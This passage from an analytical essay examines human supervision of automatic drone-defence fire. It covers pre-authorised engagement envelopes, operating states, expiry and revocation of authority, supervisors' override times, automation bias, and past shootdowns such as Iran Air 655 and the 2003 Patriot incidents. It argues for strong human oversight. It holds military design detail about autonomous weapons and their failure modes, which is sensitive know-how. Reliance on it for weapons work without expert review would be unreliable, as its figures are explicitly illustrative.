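A check can work correctly and still pass a wrong engagement, because it relies only on what the sensors and the classifier report. Halvik's unreported medical helicopter was at risk for this reason. Borghoff and colleagues produced a similar failure by feeding forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent drone into their simulation. The software declared a confirmed threat in all ten runs of each of two versions, but a response followed only in the version where the supervisor authorised it. They conclude that human authorisation is the only barrier in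 the software against forged evidence. A pre-authorised envelope removes that barrier for every track it covers.

This objection is correct, but it applies less to some bounds than to others. A wrong label does not affect the area, the time window or the total number of shots, so even if the classifier at Halvik were completely mistaken, the system could launch no more than 24 interceptors per opening, all against objects over the closed sector. These bounds protect the town and the airliners outside the closed sector, but not the helicopter inside it.

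One remedy is to compare the proposal with evidence that the classifier did not use. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for search-and-rescue drones. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a child's mitten, language and vision models assess whether it is relevant and propose where to search next. A separate statistical model maps where the missing person might be, based on how far they could have walked and which paths they would probably have taken. The check accepts proposals for areas that rank high enough on this map, sends borderline ones to a person and rejects the rest. A second, simpler check covers the time and battery power the search would need.

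The team tested the design on about 350 written cases based on ten search missions, without flying any drones. When the clue lay in a plausible place, the statistical check accepted 53% of the proposals, sent 43% to a person and rejected about 5%. When the clue lay far away, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a person and rejected 44%. The check therefore rejected more proposals when the location was implausible, but the results do not show how many of its decisions were right.

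The check is also less independent than it appears. When the language models rate a clue as relevant, the statistical model adds it to its map, which in the tests raised the approval rate for searches near the clue. A wrong rating can therefore mislead both the proposal and the check, just as a shared fault can affect two bounds. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues themselves warn of such overlapping evidence.

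Two other features would be dangerous in a weapon. The statistical check lowers its threshold for acceptance when its map is uncertain. That makes sense for a search party that has to look somewhere, but a weapon should become stricter as uncertainty grows. The check also took an average of 3 seconds to a minute, depending on the size of the search region, and a jet drone at 450 km/h covers 7.5 km in a minute.

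An air defence could use a faster check that compares the classifier's label with the national radar network's record of the same object. If the classifier labels a track an attack drone, but the network has followed the object since it took off from a hospital on an island, the check should block the shot. The lack of a record must not count as evidence for firing, because the network misses low-flying helicopters too.

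### Five operating states

The check also needs to know whether automatic fire is permitted at all at that moment. A workable design has five operating states:

- **Off:** the system neither tracks nor fires.
- **Advise only:** it tracks objects and recommends shots but cannot fire.
- **Per-target approval:** it fires only at tracks that an operator has approved.
- **Envelope open:** it also fires by itself at tracks that meet every bound.
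- **Suspended:** it continues to track but starts no engagement, even an approved one.

| From | To | Who or what may trigger the move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Advise only | Duty officer |
| Advise only | Per-target approval | Duty officer, if the rules of engagement allow firing |
| Per-target approval | Envelope open | Duty officer, if the commander's authorisation is valid and every activation condition holds |
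| Envelope open | Per-target approval | Supervisor or duty officer at any time; the system when the window ends, the shots run out or an activation condition fails |
| Per-target approval or envelope open | Suspended | Anyone at the console; the system after a sensor fault, a failed self-test or a lost link to the console |
| Suspended | Per-target approval | Duty officer, after finding and fixing the cause |
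| Any other state | Advise only or off | Duty officer |

Suspension also stops shots the operator has approved, because the fault may have misled the operator, as the failed identification system did on the Gettysburg. The duty officer cannot go straight from suspended to envelope open. A short period of per-target approval must come first, so the crew can check whether the tracks make sense again.

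The system can change its own limits only in ways that reduce what it may fire at. If it could also loosen them, the software would in effect be authorising force, and a fault or an intruder in the software could allow shots that the commander had ruled out. With tightening only, the same fault can still block shots that the commander wanted, but it cannot add any that the commander ruled out. A limit's status for a particular track may still change from "unknown" to "met", for instance when a cloud clears and the camera can see the object, but the limit itself stays the same.

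*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a component that learns. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture is a design for turning legal documents, including military orders, into rules that a machine checks before each act. The check, called a legal interlock, can allow an act, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to a central system. A learned component may study how the responsible person decided earlier cases. It may then refuse an act, narrow the system's authority or require another approval, but it can never permit something the rules deny. If it finds that the person always approves a certain kind of act, it can propose a change to the rules, which takes effect only with that person's consent.

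Tightening the limits can also do harm. When Borghoff and colleagues held the safety board's clock at zero, the board vetoed every command in all ten runs, although all its sensors worked. An attacker who can trigger such a fault can shut down automatic fire as effectively as by jamming. If a sensor fails, the system may automatically switch to the smaller envelope the commander has prepared for that case, provided the original limits would also have allowed every shot that envelope permits. Only a person may switch the system back to the original limits.

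### Expiry, revocation and lost links

An authorisation should end unless someone renews it. At Halvik the commander's authorisation covers one night, each opening lasts 20 minutes, and the evidence about a track goes out of date within seconds. In the simulated coastal defence, a confirmed threat is valid for 10 seconds and a supervisor's authorisation for 15. When Borghoff and colleagues delayed the authorisation by up to 10 seconds, a response followed in every run. With a delay of 20 seconds, no response followed in any run, because the camera had lost sight of the intruder and the threat had expired after about 18.5 seconds, before the authorisation arrived.

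The age of the evidence is easy to get wrong. In the same simulation, a threat confirmed by a camera report that was already two seconds old still received the full 10 seconds. A drone at 450 km/h flies 250 metres in those two seconds. Counting from the oldest report on which the threat depends would be safer. Borghoff and colleagues recommend this rule but have not yet built it in.

All these limits depend on a working clock. In a bench test, the researchers stopped the clock at a plausible time and then cut off the sensor readings. The safety board never detected that its data was old, although it did so after five seconds when the clock was running. An envelope check should therefore have its own timer, which no other part of the system can change.

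An authorisation can also become invalid when the conditions it was based on change. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), an unimplemented proposal for high-risk AI agents, ties each approval to the exact versions of the rules, components and context that the approver reviewed. Under that rule, new classifier software or a new map of flight corridors would close Halvik's envelope until the commander signed again.

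An authorisation that remains valid can trigger the same action twice. In an early version of the coastal simulation, each new sighting of the intruder created a mission with a new number. The software sent whichever quadcopter was nearest each time, so two quadcopters went after the same target and collided. Assigning each target only once solved the problem. Halvik's limit of two shots per track has a similar weakness. If the radar loses a track and gives it a new number, the system could fire two more shots at the same object. The shot count has to carry over whenever the new track could be the old object.

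Revocation withdraws an authorisation before it expires, but only if the message reaches the device. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the central system sends the revocation to every device concerned and cancels all permissions derived from the original. A device out of contact keeps its authority until its permission expires, so the permission's length limits how long a weapon can keep firing after revocation. Suppose a launcher's permission lasts 15 seconds and the console renews it every five seconds. A launcher that loses contact can then fire for at most 15 more seconds, and it can miss two renewals in a row without interruption. A five-minute permission would tolerate much more jamming, but the launcher could also fire for up to five minutes after the commander had ordered it to stop.

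Keeping a system running without a link is technically easy. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, a simulated drone completed a 38-minute flight despite a four-minute disconnection, because the server already held the whole plan. But when commands are based on outdated flight data, the server rejects those that start a movement and still accepts those that bring the aircraft home. A launcher that has lost its console should likewise start no new engagement but still stop if ordered to over any working link.

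Blycha and colleagues would let a military system operate for longer without a link. Before the mission, the central system loads the rules, including the permitted area, period and targets, onto a chip in the vehicle. The chip applies them without a link, and the authority lapses when the vehicle reaches one of the limits. This might suit an interceptor that patrols where jamming is certain. But nobody can stop the interceptor while it has no link, so it would be hard to call it supervised, and the American exemption for saturation attacks requires supervision. Halvik's envelope requires a working stop control, so losing the console link suspends firing.

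The architecture has no published test results, though Blycha and colleagues say simulations are under way on a supercomputer. Their worked example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, although they also discuss weapons and plan a separate paper on them. They accept that a commander and a legal officer must still judge whether an attack distinguishes between military targets and civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate. They also acknowledge that the check does not enforce any limit that was mistakenly left out of the written rules.

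### An interceptor in flight when the window closes

Halvik's duty officer opens the envelope at 02:00, so it closes at 02:20. At 02:19:30 the system launches an interceptor that flies at 450 km/h and should hit its target 60 seconds later, 7.5 km from the base. The interceptor is halfway to its target when the envelope closes.

If the interceptor carries on, it hits its target 30 seconds after the authorisation has ended. That may be harmless, but if air traffic control reopened the airspace at 02:20, a helicopter at 210 km/h could fly 1.75 km into it in those 30 seconds. If the interceptor breaks off, the attack drone keeps coming. A drone at 185 km/h is then 9 km from the base and takes nearly three minutes to arrive, which leaves plenty of time to approve and launch another interceptor. A jet drone at 450 km/h is 11 km away and arrives after 90 seconds. One operator could still deal with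 one such drone, but if eight interceptors broke off at once and each approval took 10 seconds, the eighth approval would come when its target was little more than a kilometre from the runway. The returning interceptors would also look much like attackers.

Borghoff and colleagues' simulated interceptor breaks off and returns when its mission expires after the camera has lost the intruder. That is reasonable for an unarmed aircraft with no current information about its target, but less reasonable for one that is 30 seconds from a drone it has clearly in view.

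It is better to avoid the problem before launch, which the check can do by comparing the predicted time of the hit, not the time of launch, with the end of the window. An interceptor needs 96 seconds to reach the far edge of Halvik's sector and 32 seconds to reach the near edge, so the last automatic launch would be at 02:18:24 for the far edge and 02:19:28 for the near edge. The launch at 02:19:30 would need individual approval. This would remove automatic cover against distant drones for up to 96 seconds at the end of each window.

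Predictions can still be wrong, for example if the target turns away and the interceptor has to chase it. The commander therefore needs to decide in advance what a late interceptor should do. A sensible rule would allow it up to 30 seconds to finish its attack on the same unbroken track, with no second pass and no new target. The authorisation has to state this allowance, since otherwise the software would be extending the window by itself. The airspace also has to stay closed until the 30 seconds are over. The allowance should apply only when time has run out. If the duty officer instead closes the envelope because of a hazard, such as a helicopter appearing, every interceptor that can still turn away should do so at once.

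## What a supervisor can still stop

When the duty officer at Halvik closes the envelope because of a helicopter, the order helps only if it reaches the interceptor while the interceptor can still turn away. The same applies to any override, in which a supervisor stops an engagement or closes the envelope. Every supervised system has a stop control, but some weapons fire before anyone could have seen a reason to use it.

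### The override-time test

A supervisor has a real override over an engagement only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + system response < time until nobody can recall the shot

Both sides are measured from the moment the console first shows that the system is going to engage a track. Noticing means looking at the right track, and understanding means working out that the software's label is wrong. Acting means reaching the control and using it. The system response is the delay before the stop order takes effect at the weapon. For a gun, the time on the right ends when the gun fires. For an interceptor drone, it ends when the drone is too close to its target to turn away or stops accepting commands, whichever comes first.

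Suppose a supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice a problem, 5 to understand it and 1 to act, and the system takes 2 more to respond, for a total of 11 seconds. These figures and the weapon times in the next paragraphs are illustrative.

A close-in gun opens fire 8 seconds after the engagement appears on the console, 3 seconds before a stop order can take effect. Nobody can stop the first burst, but the supervisor may prevent a second. Such a gun might still count as supervised under the American definition if its operators can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, even though the first burst could hit a helicopter crew.

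The commander could restore the override by making the gun wait another four seconds. In that time a jet drone at 450 km/h comes 500 metres closer, a quarter of the range of a gun that reaches 2 km. A propeller drone at 185 km/h comes only about 200 metres closer, so the delay is much easier to accept against slow drones. Halvik's commander chose individual approval for the gun instead. If the operator is too slow to approve a shot, the gun doesn't fire, which is safer for the helicopter but more dangerous for the base.

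When an interceptor drone is 45 seconds from the point of no return, the same 11 seconds leave 34 to spare, so the supervisor can still override it. If the interceptor hands control to its onboard software for the last 15 seconds and then accepts no commands, the supervisor has 30 seconds instead of 45, which is still enough. If jamming cuts the radio link, the supervisor can't override the interceptor, however far it still has to fly.

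This test should use a reaction time that nearly all supervisors can meet, rather than the average. If supervisors need 7 seconds on average but one in ten needs more than 12, a force relying on the average may conclude that they can override the gun, yet at least a tenth of their attempts would fail. The force should measure reaction times in exercises, at night and with tired crews.

### Twelve engagements at once

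The supervisor in the interceptor example had only one engagement to watch. Suppose there are twelve, and the supervisor looks at each for 5 seconds in turn, so that one round takes a minute. If a wrong engagement begins just after its turn has passed, the supervisor may not see it for nearly 60 seconds. Stopping it takes another 11, for a total of nearly 71 seconds when only 45 are available. The supervisor can no longer be sure of stopping a wrong engagement in time, even though the interceptor, the link and the stop control are the same as before.

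The supervisor might still be lucky. The look has to begin within the first 34 seconds, so if the turn comes at a random point in the round, the chance of being in time is 34 in 60, or about 57%. A smaller number of engagements brings back the guarantee:

| Engagements per supervisor | Time for one round | Longest time until a stop takes effect | Soon enough for a 45 s limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 s | 31 s | Yes |
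| 6 | 30 s | 41 s | Yes |
| 7 | 35 s | 46 s | No |
| 12 | 60 s | 71 s | No |

The table assumes that only one engagement is wrong. If two out of six are wrong, the supervisor spends 11 seconds on one of them, and the stop for the other may take effect only after 52 seconds. With four engagements, this falls to 42 seconds, so one person can watch at most four if the commander wants time for two interventions.

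### Patriot in 2003

Real crews have had far more than 11 seconds and still hit the wrong aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, the console of the Patriot battery in Kuwait showed the British Tornado, which was starting its descent, as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the crew. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

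The software first misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew accepted that label. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had trained mainly on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had time to hold fire, but their training discouraged it. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the radar.

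*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command investigated and blamed a failure of the jet's transponder, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault and that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted those rules and the crew's training among the causes. The British account is more useful to anyone designing a supervised system because it explains how a crew could kill two allies while acting as it had been trained to.

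On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre took the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre relied on their reports, so the agreement between them may have given false reassurance. The official summary did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. It described a command centre that had to act quickly and ordered the targeted battery to launch status.

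*Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that the officer who gave that order wanted the launchers ready in case a shot became necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, people accepted the false track and readied the weapon, but nobody decided to fire. To override the launch, someone would have had to realise within seconds that the order to ready the launchers would make them fire.

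Commanders then barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board wrote that greater operator control would also require changes to Patriot's software, displays and training.

On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after noticing that a ground radar was tracking the aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a brief account by a military news site, reports that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is correct, the supervisors had good reason to leave, but the battery could have fired with nobody there to stop it. A system like Halvik's would need to detect when nobody is at the console and switch itself out of the automatic state.

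### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reconstruct how it happened. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, flying directly towards them at about 450 knots (830 km/h). They sent warnings on military and civilian channels and interpreted the lack of an answer as hostile intent, although the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

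The aircraft appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. During those four minutes he received a report that it was descending, as an attacker might. The aircraft was actually climbing, and the Aegis system displayed this correctly, but nobody senior checked the display.

A change of track number probably contributed to the misreading. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who asked about 4474 would have received information about the wrong aircraft.

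The officers on the Sides had the same radar data as those on the Vincennes, but their captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that the Vincennes launched its missiles. The data therefore allowed a correct judgement, but the captain of the Vincennes was under more pressure. He was fighting gunboats and had a recent disaster in mind. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and two missiles from that jet killed 37 sailors. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf.

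The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to judge this. The investigators thought combat stress had probably been a significant factor, and also mentioned how little time the captain had. But those four minutes were more than twenty times the 11 seconds in the example, and the crew used them to collect evidence for the wrong conclusion. The Navy spent seven years on research that included human factors, then changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

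### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defence was on high alert because Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. The misaligned launcher made the console show Flight 752 approaching from the south-west, when it was climbing away from the airport. According to Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. That would be one second too short for the 11-second override.

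But that deadline existed only because of the mistake. The airliner was no threat to the launcher, so the operator could have waited indefinitely without any harm to it. A supervisor who accepts that an aircraft is a threat usually accepts the deadline that comes with it. In an automatic system, the software would calculate the time left from the same wrong direction and show the supervisor a countdown for an attack that was not happening.

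Iran's civil aviation investigators attributed the shootdown to the misalignment and to an operator who fired without the permission he needed. The Canadian government's forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. It held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made this possible, including their decision to leave the airspace open. They could have closed it hours earlier, when there was no time pressure.

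### Machine errors and human errors

A person decided to fire on the Tornado and on both airliners. The equipment gave a false label in one case and a false direction in another, but the Aegis system on the Vincennes had the correct altitude for Iran Air Flight 655. Bode and Watts note that some analysts think the Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little, because they overlooked what it displayed. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado trusted the machine too much. An instruction to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655.

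An automatic mode that relied on the same label would also have fired at the Tornado, and sooner, so the number of human mistakes in these accidents does not by itself justify more autonomy. The crew had to act to fire, which gave them at least one chance to hesitate. Under operator supervision, the system fires unless someone stops it. A person who accepts a false label when asked to approve a shot is unlikely to reject it under that arrangement.

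Bode and Watts argue that militaries have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose control is sometimes meaningless. They base this on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a close study of four that brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. Studying failures cannot show how often supervisors prevent mistakes, because a prevented mistake seldom leads to a public inquiry. The accidents do support their narrower point that a supervisor needs more than the ability to stop a shot. Bode and Watts say a supervisor must also understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output.

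All three affect how long an operator needs to understand the situation in the override-time test. An operator who knows that the software often mistakes a descending jet for a missile may need five seconds to become suspicious, while one who doesn't know this may need more than a minute.

### Recent cases

The most detailed recent inquiry concerns USS Gettysburg, which shot down a Super Hornet in December 2024. The US Navy published its report a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they mistook two jets that appeared as "unknown" for Houthi missiles. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

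Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain, an officer who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to TWZ, people on the ship ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. A prompt general halt might have prevented the second missile, which missed its target by one or two aircraft lengths.

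The inquiry concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also reports that the cruiser Gettysburg lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, so its crew had little practice in recognising how the group's aircraft behaved.

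A few days later, on 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet approached Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. Fragments hit it at 5:13, eight minutes before Russia ordered the airspace closed, according to Turan's *Kazakh preliminary report on jet crash backs Azerbaijani assertions*. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin admitted Russian responsibility in October 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025), which also describes a leaked note in which a Russian captain apparently took responsibility for passing on the final order to fire. If the note is genuine, the decision to fire was made by a human in this case too.

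Kazakhstan's investigators have been more cautious. They presumed that warhead parts had damaged the aircraft but could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* says the final report is still to come. An envelope with Halvik's activation conditions would have been inactive at 5:13 whatever the final report concludes about the weapon, because civilian aircraft were still flying.

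The war between the United States and Iran has produced three more cases in 2026:

- **Kuwait, March.** Three American F-15Es went down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. That may suggest a missile battery, but the suspected shooter is at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.
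- **Bahrain, 9 March.** An explosion over a residential area injured 32 civilians. The American military first described it as an Iranian drone strike. Bahrain later said that a Patriot had taken part in intercepting a drone there, as Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026), in *Bahrain cites Patriot interception*, report. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and noted that there was no debris from an Iranian drone.
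- **Strait of Hormuz, 4 December.** The pilot of an American F-16 ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted by Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet, and the investigation is continuing.

No published account of these cases blames an automatic firing mode, but that is only weak evidence that such modes are safe. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that outsiders generally cannot verify what part an operator played in a strike. The cases do show that friendly fire remains common when people decide to fire, especially in the confusion during and just after a raid.

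In Bahrain, the label on the track may well have been correct. A supervisor who only checked whether labels matched the aircraft would have seen nothing wrong with firing at a real drone, even above a row of houses. Supervisors therefore also need to see where an interception will happen and where the debris will fall.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make a supervisor act on a false alarm, or do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. In an automatic firing mode, doing nothing is the greater danger because the system fires unless the supervisor stops it.

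The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several gauges to watch. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention but missed a few events. Students without the aid responded to 97% of these events, while students with it responded to 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although they could see the correct reading on the gauges and knew the gauges were reliable.

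Professionals make these mistakes too. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut down the engine, even though other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A crew may sincerely but wrongly report that it checked the other evidence before a shot.

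High reliability makes people worse at noticing failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automatic system that monitored the engines. The volunteers detected 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They did much better when watching the system was their only task, so the problem was partly divided attention.

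The supervisor of twelve interceptors had a 57% chance of looking in time. If the supervisor then recognised only 33% of wrong engagements, the override would succeed about 19% of the time. This is a rough illustration, because the 33% is a laboratory rate for engine failures that may not apply to air defence, and because late looks and missed errors may occur together. But a safety case that assumed the supervisor would stop every mistake would need very good evidence.

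General familiarity with AI does not reliably prevent supervisors from trusting it too much. In 2024 Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm. People with very little knowledge of AI tended to distrust the advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some supervisors too trusting. They need practice with the failures of the particular system they watch.

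### Loss of skill

People also lose skills that they leave to a machine. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. These mental skills are much closer to what an air defence supervisor needs.

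A larger set of figures comes from medicine. In 2025, a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń reported on 19 doctors in Poland who had each carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies and whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during the procedure. Within months, the doctors appear to have become worse at finding growths on their own. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% a few months after. The team compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

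A drone-defence crew's skill at identifying tracks is most likely to fail when they most need it. If a sensor fault suspends Halvik's automatic fire during a raid, the duty officer has to restart with per-target approval. The crew must then identify tracks themselves, with degraded sensors and drones already on the way. If the system has done that work for six months, they may be slow or careless. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the machine takes over the routine work and the operator still handles the difficult cases, but with less practice.

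Regular shifts spent identifying and approving tracks by hand would help crews keep the skill. These are best done in exercises or against slow drones with plenty of warning, because practising during a saturation attack could let drones through. Exercises should also include tracks that the software is set to mislabel. Its reliability would then vary, as it did in the condition in which Parasuraman's volunteers detected most failures, and the results would show how many wrong engagements each supervisor notices.

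### Limiting what each supervisor watches

The simplest protection against overload is a limit on how many engagements one supervisor may have open at once. The limit would be six in the example with 45-second interceptors, or four if the commander wants time for two interventions. The envelope check can enforce this limit by holding the next launch until an earlier engagement ends. Halvik's limit of 24 shots per opening would not prevent overload, because the system could launch all 24 within a few seconds.

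The limit brings back some of the queue that automatic fire was supposed to remove. In the earlier raid of 40 drones at 450 km/h, detected 10 km away, one supervisor with a limit of six could cover six drones at a time. The supervisor would have little chance of covering a second group, because each interception takes a minute and the drones arrive after 80 seconds. Covering all 40 takes seven supervisors, compared with the 20 operators needed to approve each shot. A commander with only one supervisor has to choose between a smaller automatic defence and a larger one that nobody can reliably stop.

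The risk assessment should state explicitly whether it relies on the supervisor as a safeguard, since the console will look the same either way. If the commander lets one person watch twelve interceptors, the assessment should assume that person will help only occasionally and rely on the pre-authorised bounds for protection. It may also be reasonable for an engagement over open sea to count less towards the limit on how many one person can supervise than an engagement near the edge of a flight corridor.

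### Alerts for unusual cases

A console can also reduce the supervisor's workload by flagging only engagements that differ from the usual pattern. It might flag a track that only just meets a bound, sensors that disagree, or an object that climbs when an attacker would normally dive. The accidents suggest that it should also flag a change of track number or a neighbouring crew's different identification of the same object.

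Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 engagements are wrong, and that the console raises an alert for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The supervisor sees 107 alerts, of which 8 are justified, and can spend longer on each than if they had to examine all 1,000 engagements. But there are about twelve false alerts for every justified one, so supervisors may start to dismiss alerts by habit. The other two wrong engagements produce no alert, and the experiments suggest that people who rely on an aid often miss what it doesn't report.

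A lower alert threshold would catch more errors but also produce more false alerts. The right setting depends on how many alerts a supervisor can check during a raid, so designers should choose it together with the limit on simultaneous engagements. Holding fire on an alerted track until the supervisor has checked it, if time allows, would also be sensible. That engagement would then require the supervisor's approval and would not go ahead by default if the supervisor were distracted.

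Unreported aircraft remain a weakness of this method. The medical helicopter at Halvik flew at a normal speed for an attack drone and came from the expected direction. If both the radar and the camera misidentified it as a drone, nothing about the engagement would look unusual. Occasional random checks of tracks would give the supervisor some chance of finding such errors, but not enough to protect a particular helicopter.

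### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displayed its classifications as icons on a screen. An icon is quick to read, but an operator who sees the symbol for a missile cannot tell whether the object matched the criteria closely or barely. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have waited if the display had shown that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile using broad criteria and a missing IFF reply.

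A better display would show, beside the label, an arrow for climbing or descending, the object's path since detection, and the place where the interception would occur. An arrow would have helped on the Vincennes, where the correct altitude was available but someone misread it. The display should also mark missing evidence clearly and distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working". The Gettysburg's watch team did not know that IFF was not working. If a track's number changes, the old number should stay visible beside the new one and should not be given to another aircraft for some time.

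More information can also slow the supervisor down. Bode and Watts cite specialists who doubted that even a well-trained crew under stress could handle the volume of data from Aegis. If a fuller display raises the time to understand from 5 seconds to 9, the total rises from 11 to 15, and the safe number of interceptors per supervisor falls from six to five (5 × 5 + 15 = 40 seconds). The fuller display may still be worth using if it helps supervisors recognise many more errors, but only a trial with real crews could show whether it does.

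### Stopping a whole sector

One control should stop every engagement in a sector, so that a supervisor who learns that a helicopter has entered doesn't have to find out which of twelve interceptors threatens it. The 11 seconds then apply once to the whole group, and the supervisor needs to understand only that something is wrong. On the Gettysburg, a general halt would have been right as soon as someone reported that the ship was firing at friendly jets.

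Recalling interceptors leaves the attack drones they were chasing free to continue. If eight of twelve interceptors can still turn back, eight drones have a clear path to the base until new interceptors take off. A supervisor who knows this may delay the recall to look for more evidence. A control that pauses new launches for 20 seconds, without affecting interceptors already in flight, is therefore useful as well. The pause would not save a helicopter that an interceptor is already chasing, but it would limit a suspected error to the interceptors already launched. Dividing the area into smaller sectors also reduces the number of drones left unopposed by a recall, provided the supervisor can see at once which sector an aircraft is in.

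Anyone at the console should be able to use either control without asking a superior. On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people near the captain failed to correct his misunderstanding of the situation, and a junior sailor may find it easier to press a pause button than to contradict an officer during an attack. After a pause, automatic fire should resume only if the duty officer confirms it. Otherwise, the system should return to requiring approval for each target, even though some drones may then get through.

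## Who answers for a shot that nobody approved

Suppose the software picks the unreported medical helicopter as a target and one of Halvik's interceptors hits it. No court can try the software. The base commander signed the envelope that afternoon and is asleep. The duty officer checked all four activation conditions before opening it, and the supervisor was watching a different interceptor.

The state may have to pay compensation for the deaths, and the force may discipline someone for carelessness. A court may convict someone of a war crime, though it would usually have to find that the accused meant to attack civilians, knew it would happen or, in the view of some courts, was reckless about it. Often no individual is held responsible, even when people approved the shot. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without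 admitting liability, and the Navy punished nobody on the ship. Having people approve each target therefore doesn't guarantee accountability, and an envelope should be judged by whether it makes accountability weaker than it is when they do.

### The argument for authorising in advance

The case that an envelope can carry human responsibility has four steps:

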